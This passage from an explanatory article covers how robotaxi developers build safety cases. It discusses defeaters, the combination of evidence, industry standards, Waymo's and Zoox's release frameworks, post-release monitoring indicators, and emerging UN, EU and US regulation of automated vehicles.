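But reviewing only a fleet's crashes gives a distorted picture of its safety. Suppose careful human drivers would have had 100 crashes over some distance, and robotaxis have 30. The human drivers would also have had 25 of those 30 crashes, but would have avoided the other five. Investigators who review each crash will find the five failures but won't see the 75 crashes that the robotaxis avoided. If they banned the fleet for those five and careful human drivers took over its trips, there would be 70 more crashes.

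This is a strong reason not to replace averages with case-by-case judgement, but the two can serve different purposes. The average shows whether the fleet reduces harm overall, while the five failures may reveal a fault that engineers can fix. Koopman's list of requirements starts with being safer than human drivers on average, then adds others, including avoiding negligent driving and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people. The UK Act similarly calls for both careful driving and safer roads, and the Department for Transport suggests that its principles could also help officials judge individual collisions once a vehicle is on the road.

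Hindsight can distort these judgements, as it can human raters' scores. Assessors can reduce this bias by also judging uneventful recordings, without being told how each recording ended. If careful drivers pass that queue at 10 mph every morning, a robotaxi that passes it at 17 mph is driving too fast even on mornings when no child runs out.

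## Combining the evidence in a safety case

Each argument so far covers only part of what a robotaxi has to do. A crash record describes earlier software on familiar streets, a reference driver shows how fast a person would react to a surprise, and a proof about braking applies only while its assumptions hold. Before releasing new software, a company has to combine this evidence and explain why it is enough. *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021), from the driverless-lorry developer Aurora, gives this reason for writing a safety case: "no single piece of evidence captures the totality of safety".

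A safety case starts with a claim about the whole vehicle. Engineers divide it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support directly with evidence. At every division, they have to explain why the smaller claims together establish the larger one. That explanation can be wrong even if all the smaller claims are true.

### A small example

Suppose a company has a robotaxi with an end-to-end policy and a safety filter, and wants to claim that release 12 of the software is acceptably safe in the centre of one city, by day, at up to 50 km/h. The safety case might rest on five smaller claims.

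| Claim | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects the people and vehicles it must avoid | Detection rates on labelled recordings from the city | The recordings show very few wheelchair users |
| The filter prevents avoidable collisions with anything the car detects | A proof, plus braking tests on wet and dry roads | Other drivers brake harder than the proof assumes |
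| Where no rule applies, the policy drives as well as a careful person | Simulated hazards and ratings of recorded drives | Nobody thought to simulate a police traffic break |
| Release 12 will injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do | The crash record of earlier releases and a predicted rate for this one | Retraining changed how the car drives |
| The company will notice if any of this stops being true | Monitoring data and drills with remote staff | The car doesn't record some near misses |

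Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. Some defeaters are evidence that a claim is false, such as a recording of the car hitting a cyclist it had detected. Others cast doubt on the evidence, for example if the people who labelled the recordings missed the same pedestrians as the network. A defeater can also be a reason why the claim doesn't follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound. For example, excellent detection in July doesn't show that the car will detect pedestrians against a low winter sun.

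The engineers must answer each doubt or record why they accept it. For the first one, they could collect 300 encounters with wheelchair users. If the car detected the person in time in all 300, they could use the formula for a record without failures to conclude with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 3/300, or 1%. A miss rate of 1% would still be far too high, so the engineers might collect more recordings, or make the filter keep clear of every solid object whether or not the car recognises it as a person.

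The doubt about the traffic break is harder to answer, because simulating one more hazard doesn't show that the list of hazards is complete. Engineers can only argue for that indirectly. If 1,000 hours of driving in September revealed 40 new kinds of hazard and 1,000 hours in October revealed three, engineers have probably found most of the common ones. Very rare hazards would hardly affect either count, so some could still be missing. The safety case doesn't rule this out, but it shows a reviewer which claim depends on the list being complete.

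### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction, treats a gap in the specification as a possible cause of harm, just like a weak sensor. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. Where examples replace a written requirement, the data partly determine what the component learns to do, so it calls for requirements and checks on the data sets as well as the network. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, gives guidance on designing and testing whole automated vehicles. It combines several kinds of testing with monitoring in the field, which can reveal requirements that the designers missed.

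UL 4600, a US standard for safety cases, gives developers long lists of topics to address but sets no pass mark for driving. It also requires independent assessment and feedback from the road, so that developers revise the argument when something unexpected happens.

The University of York has published two methods for building the argument, AMLAS for a single machine-learning component and SACE for the whole vehicle. In AMLAS, engineers translate a safety requirement for the vehicle into measurable ones for the component, such as a detection rate at 50 metres, and must justify the translation. This assumes that someone has already stated the vehicle's requirement. SACE starts earlier, with the vehicle's surroundings and the dangerous situations that could arise there, and also covers what the vehicle will do if it leaves the conditions it was designed for. With all six documents, the developer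 still has to argue that the requirements are complete enough.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria Waymo uses to decide whether to approve a release. Six concern how the car drives: its predicted crash rate, reactions in emergencies, compliance with traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, handling of the most dangerous situations, and how often it stops or gets stuck where it shouldn't. The other six cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, verification, the handling of software bugs, risk management and monitoring after release.

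Two of the criteria deal with requirements that nobody wrote down. For risk management, engineers compare how they intended the car to behave with how it behaves in simulation or on the road. If the risk from a difference is still above "very low" after they have tried to reduce it, they must track the difference as an "escalated issue" with a deadline. For the most dangerous situations, they consider how quickly they are still discovering new ones. Both methods can find a missing rule if someone recognises the behaviour as wrong.

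Waymo sets a target for each criterion before the review. A specialist responsible for each method reports the results, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. Favarò and colleagues say that a complete numerical sum of such different risks is "not currently achievable", so the board makes a judgement based on all twelve criteria. No criterion automatically outranks the others. A single failing indicator seldom determines the decision, although single events have blocked releases.

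The board can also approve a release with limits, such as excluding dense fog, starting with part of the fleet, capping the total miles, or allowing fewer miles in a city where conditions are less certain. Suppose a release is expected to injure one person per million miles, but an undetected fault could raise that to ten. If the first stage is 100,000 miles, the company can expect at most about one injury before it reviews the results. The cap limits the total harm but doesn't reduce the risk to a pedestrian who encounters one of the cars during those miles.

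According to *Safe to Deploy*, Waymo then uses its crash data to check its predictions. Waymo has published the criteria but not all the targets, so outsiders can't tell how far the board would let a good result on one criterion make up for a poor result on another.

### Zoox's total risk

In a framework published in August, Zoox (2026) adds together the estimated risks from driving software, the vehicle and operations, including mistakes by the remote staff who advise the cars. The result is a prediction of miles per collision, per injury and per death. Before any safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operations, these figures must meet targets that Zoox describes as "significantly safer" than human driving on a similar mix of roads.

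Zoox tests the driving software with a program that searches simulated situations for the conditions most likely to cause a collision, then varies them. It weights the results by how often its fleet encounters such conditions. Zoox also replays recorded drives with the new software, and stages situations on a closed course when they are hard to simulate accurately.

Suppose these methods predict 0.5 injuries per million miles from the software, 0.1 from vehicle faults and 0.2 from operations. The total is 0.8, or one injury every 1.25 million miles. Adding the risks shows which improvements would help most. Halving the software risk would lower the total by 31%, while halving the risk from vehicle faults would lower it by only 6%. But the total leaves out any hazard that nobody identified, however dangerous it is.

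A small doubt about the analysis can therefore outweigh the estimate. Suppose the analysis predicts a tenth of the human death rate, but there is a 1% chance that it missed a fault that makes the car 100 times as deadly as a human driver. The expected death rate, as a multiple of the human one, is

$$0.99 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times 100 \approx 1.1$$

so the car would be slightly worse than human drivers on average, almost entirely because of that 1%.

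Zoox relies more on analysis than Waymo did because its robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so the company could not first drive it for millions of supervised miles. In Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*, Zoox vice president Qi Hommes said that three million miles of driving now gave the company "quite a high confidence in our analytical prediction". That distance is enough for a rough check on injuries, since human drivers would have about ten injury crashes over it at Waymo's benchmark rate for Austin. At the US death rate, they would cause only 0.03 deaths, so Zoox's prediction about deaths still depends almost entirely on the analysis.

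Zoox acknowledges that a measure based on likelihood and severity is not sufficient for rare emergencies, so it also tests the robotaxi in a separate set of simulated emergencies, where it must do at least as well as an ordinary human driver. A release can therefore fail even if its total risk is low. This makes Zoox's method more like Waymo's, and both companies also predict crash rates and compare them with human rates. The main difference is that Zoox commits to a numerical limit, while Waymo's board weighs the criteria against each other.

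A numerical limit is a stronger commitment if outsiders know the number. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out that Zoox never defines "significantly safer" or gives its fleet's current figure. Waymo doesn't publish all its targets either, but other researchers can check the outcome from its crash record.

Waymo designed its criteria to work with any driving technology, and Zoox's total depends on what the car does, whatever software it runs. Both approaches can therefore work for a learned policy that nobody can interpret. But evidence about past behaviour doesn't explain why the policy should handle an unfamiliar scene.

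### Why confidence doesn't simply add up

In the small example, suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the five claims, and the top claim depends on all of them. If the doubts are independent, the reviewer should be only 77% confident that all five are true (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). If the doubts overlap completely, the figure stays at 95%, and if no two claims can be false together, it falls to 75%. A real case has many more claims, and with 50 independent ones at 95% each, confidence would fall to 8%.

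Several pieces of evidence for the same claim can give more assurance than one. If a simulation and a set of track tests each have a 5% chance of missing a fault, and they miss faults independently, both will miss it only 0.25% of the time. But if engineers chose the situations for both from the same list, both will miss any hazard that isn't on the list, and together they give a reviewer little more assurance than either would alone.

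These percentages are also judgements, since nobody can measure how often such arguments are wrong. The calculation is more useful for finding the weakest claims than for producing a final figure.

### Monitoring the assumptions

Monitoring after release can show that part of the argument is wrong before anyone gets hurt. In the example, the filter's proof assumes that other vehicles brake at no more than 8 m/s². The car can count how often one brakes harder. If the engineers expected this once in a million miles and it happens five times in the first 100,000, the assumption is wrong, even without a collision. The company should then lower the car's speed or increase its following distance, correct the limit and repeat the proof.

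UL 4600 calls such a measure a safety performance indicator. The European Commission tested two of them on recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the Commission's October 2026 paper. The better one, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, rated a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883). This indicator is useful for following trends across a fleet, but it would not reveal a car driving past a stopped school bus on an otherwise clear road. Each important assumption therefore needs its own indicator.

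Zoox had to correct its software in July 2026, a month before it published the framework. The Next Web reported that one of its cars in Las Vegas had not recognised thick smoke and had entered the scene of an ongoing fire. The recall covers the whole fleet of 105 vehicles, and according to NHTSA's notice (2026), the software could let them enter areas of low visibility. Any risk estimate that had assumed the cars would detect smoke was too low. Updating the software fixes the car, but the engineers also need to find out why their analysis missed or underestimated the problem, since it may have the same weakness for dust or steam.

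Both companies' procedures allow them to suspend service when monitoring reveals a new risk. Zoox says it may "restrict, pause, or ground" operations if the risk exceeds an acceptable level. This makes monitoring part of the safety argument, but only for problems that give some warning, since a rare fault may go undetected until it kills someone.

### Where the law requires a safety case

The UN rules approved in June 2026 would require manufacturers to present a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the January draft by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". The draft sets broad requirements, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no numerical performance thresholds. Manufacturers would also have to maintain an audited safety management system and report serious incidents after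 release.

The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under the 1958 treaty, countries accept each other's vehicle approvals. The version under this treaty, UN Regulation 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The period for objections ends on 30 January 2027, and the regulation will take effect on the day of its adoption, according to the United Nations notice. The other version falls under a 1998 treaty whose parties include the United States, Canada and China. It has no effect on manufacturers until a country writes it into national law.

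Similarly, the European Union's 2022 regulation already requires documents demonstrating that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant situations and throughout its lifetime. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that the regulation uses this notion of safety consistently but does not make clear how a manufacturer should address anything beyond overall accident statistics.

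No US federal rule requires a safety case. Sidley says the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text, although the text may influence American regulators. Federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. Safety cases fit poorly into this system because they are most useful where nobody can write an objective requirement.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA has instead started work on voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. It has withdrawn an earlier proposal for a voluntary federal programme to evaluate automated vehicles (Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)). Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the administration is also developing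 requirements for how the cars behave on the road, and Congress has been considering a federal framework.

California regulates driverless cars through permits. In 2025 its Department of Motor Vehicles proposed requiring permit applicants to submit a safety case. The state can also demand evidence about one part of the operational design domain, as it did for freeways after Waymo's cars entered work zones.

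### Companies as their own judges

In the United States, the company that writes a safety case usually also decides whether it is good enough. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, warned NHTSA that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" and asked for independent assessment. It also argued that a comparison with a careful human driver is not enough without objective criteria for measuring it.

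Guidance proposed for the UN rules would leave that comparison to the manufacturer. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they apply the idea of a "competent and careful" driver, and no single approach is presumed better. An authority may therefore receive two safety cases that it can't easily compare. A fixed test would solve this but bring back the problem of defining good driving in advance. Authorities can still question the manufacturer's reasoning, audit its processes and ask for demonstrations or further tests.

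Such questions are harder to answer for end-to-end systems. Japan told a UN working group in October 2026 that limited insight into these systems' decisions makes it hard to reproduce their behaviour and find the causes of accidents. Japan proposed identifying these problems first and then deciding whether such systems need separate requirements.

People who set out to show that a vehicle is safe may overlook evidence that it isn't. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe. Its long record without such an accident had encouraged that belief.

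Waymo tries to reduce this bias by separating the people who write its safety case from those who develop and run its test methods. The test specialists check that the case describes their methods correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. Favarò and colleagues expect this separation to help find defeaters. It should, but the final reviewer still works for a company that wants to release the software. An outside reviewer whose job was to defeat the argument would have less reason to accept a weak answer. Publishing the case would let other experts try too, although companies may withhold details those experts need.

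### Software updates

Every update can invalidate some of the evidence. With conventional software, engineers may be able to show that a change to route planning does not affect the braking code, and so keep the evidence about braking. Retraining an end-to-end policy can change its behaviour in any situation, including those unrelated to the reason for the update. The proof for an independent safety filter and the evidence about the brakes and tyres still hold, but engineers need to recheck the evidence about how the policy drives.

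Zoox updates its safety case before each safety-relevant release, and Waymo compares the predicted crashes of each release with those of earlier ones. The Netherlands has proposed that UN rules regulate how a company manages data, training, testing and changes, so that each new model version would not need separate approval. This would make frequent updates practical but place more trust in the process, and a well-run process can still release a bad model, as Waymo's August 2025 update showed.

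The safety researcher Simon Burton has argued for treating assurance as iterative. Engineers identify where they are most uncertain, then gather evidence, change the design or narrow the operational design domain, and revise the argument accordingly. On this view, a safety case that changes often may be working properly. In the small example, the company could begin with streets away from schools and motorways, and add harder ones only after it had reduced the relevant uncertainties. But in the first version of the case, the company must still justify driving the car among people who never agreed to help it gather evidence for later versions.
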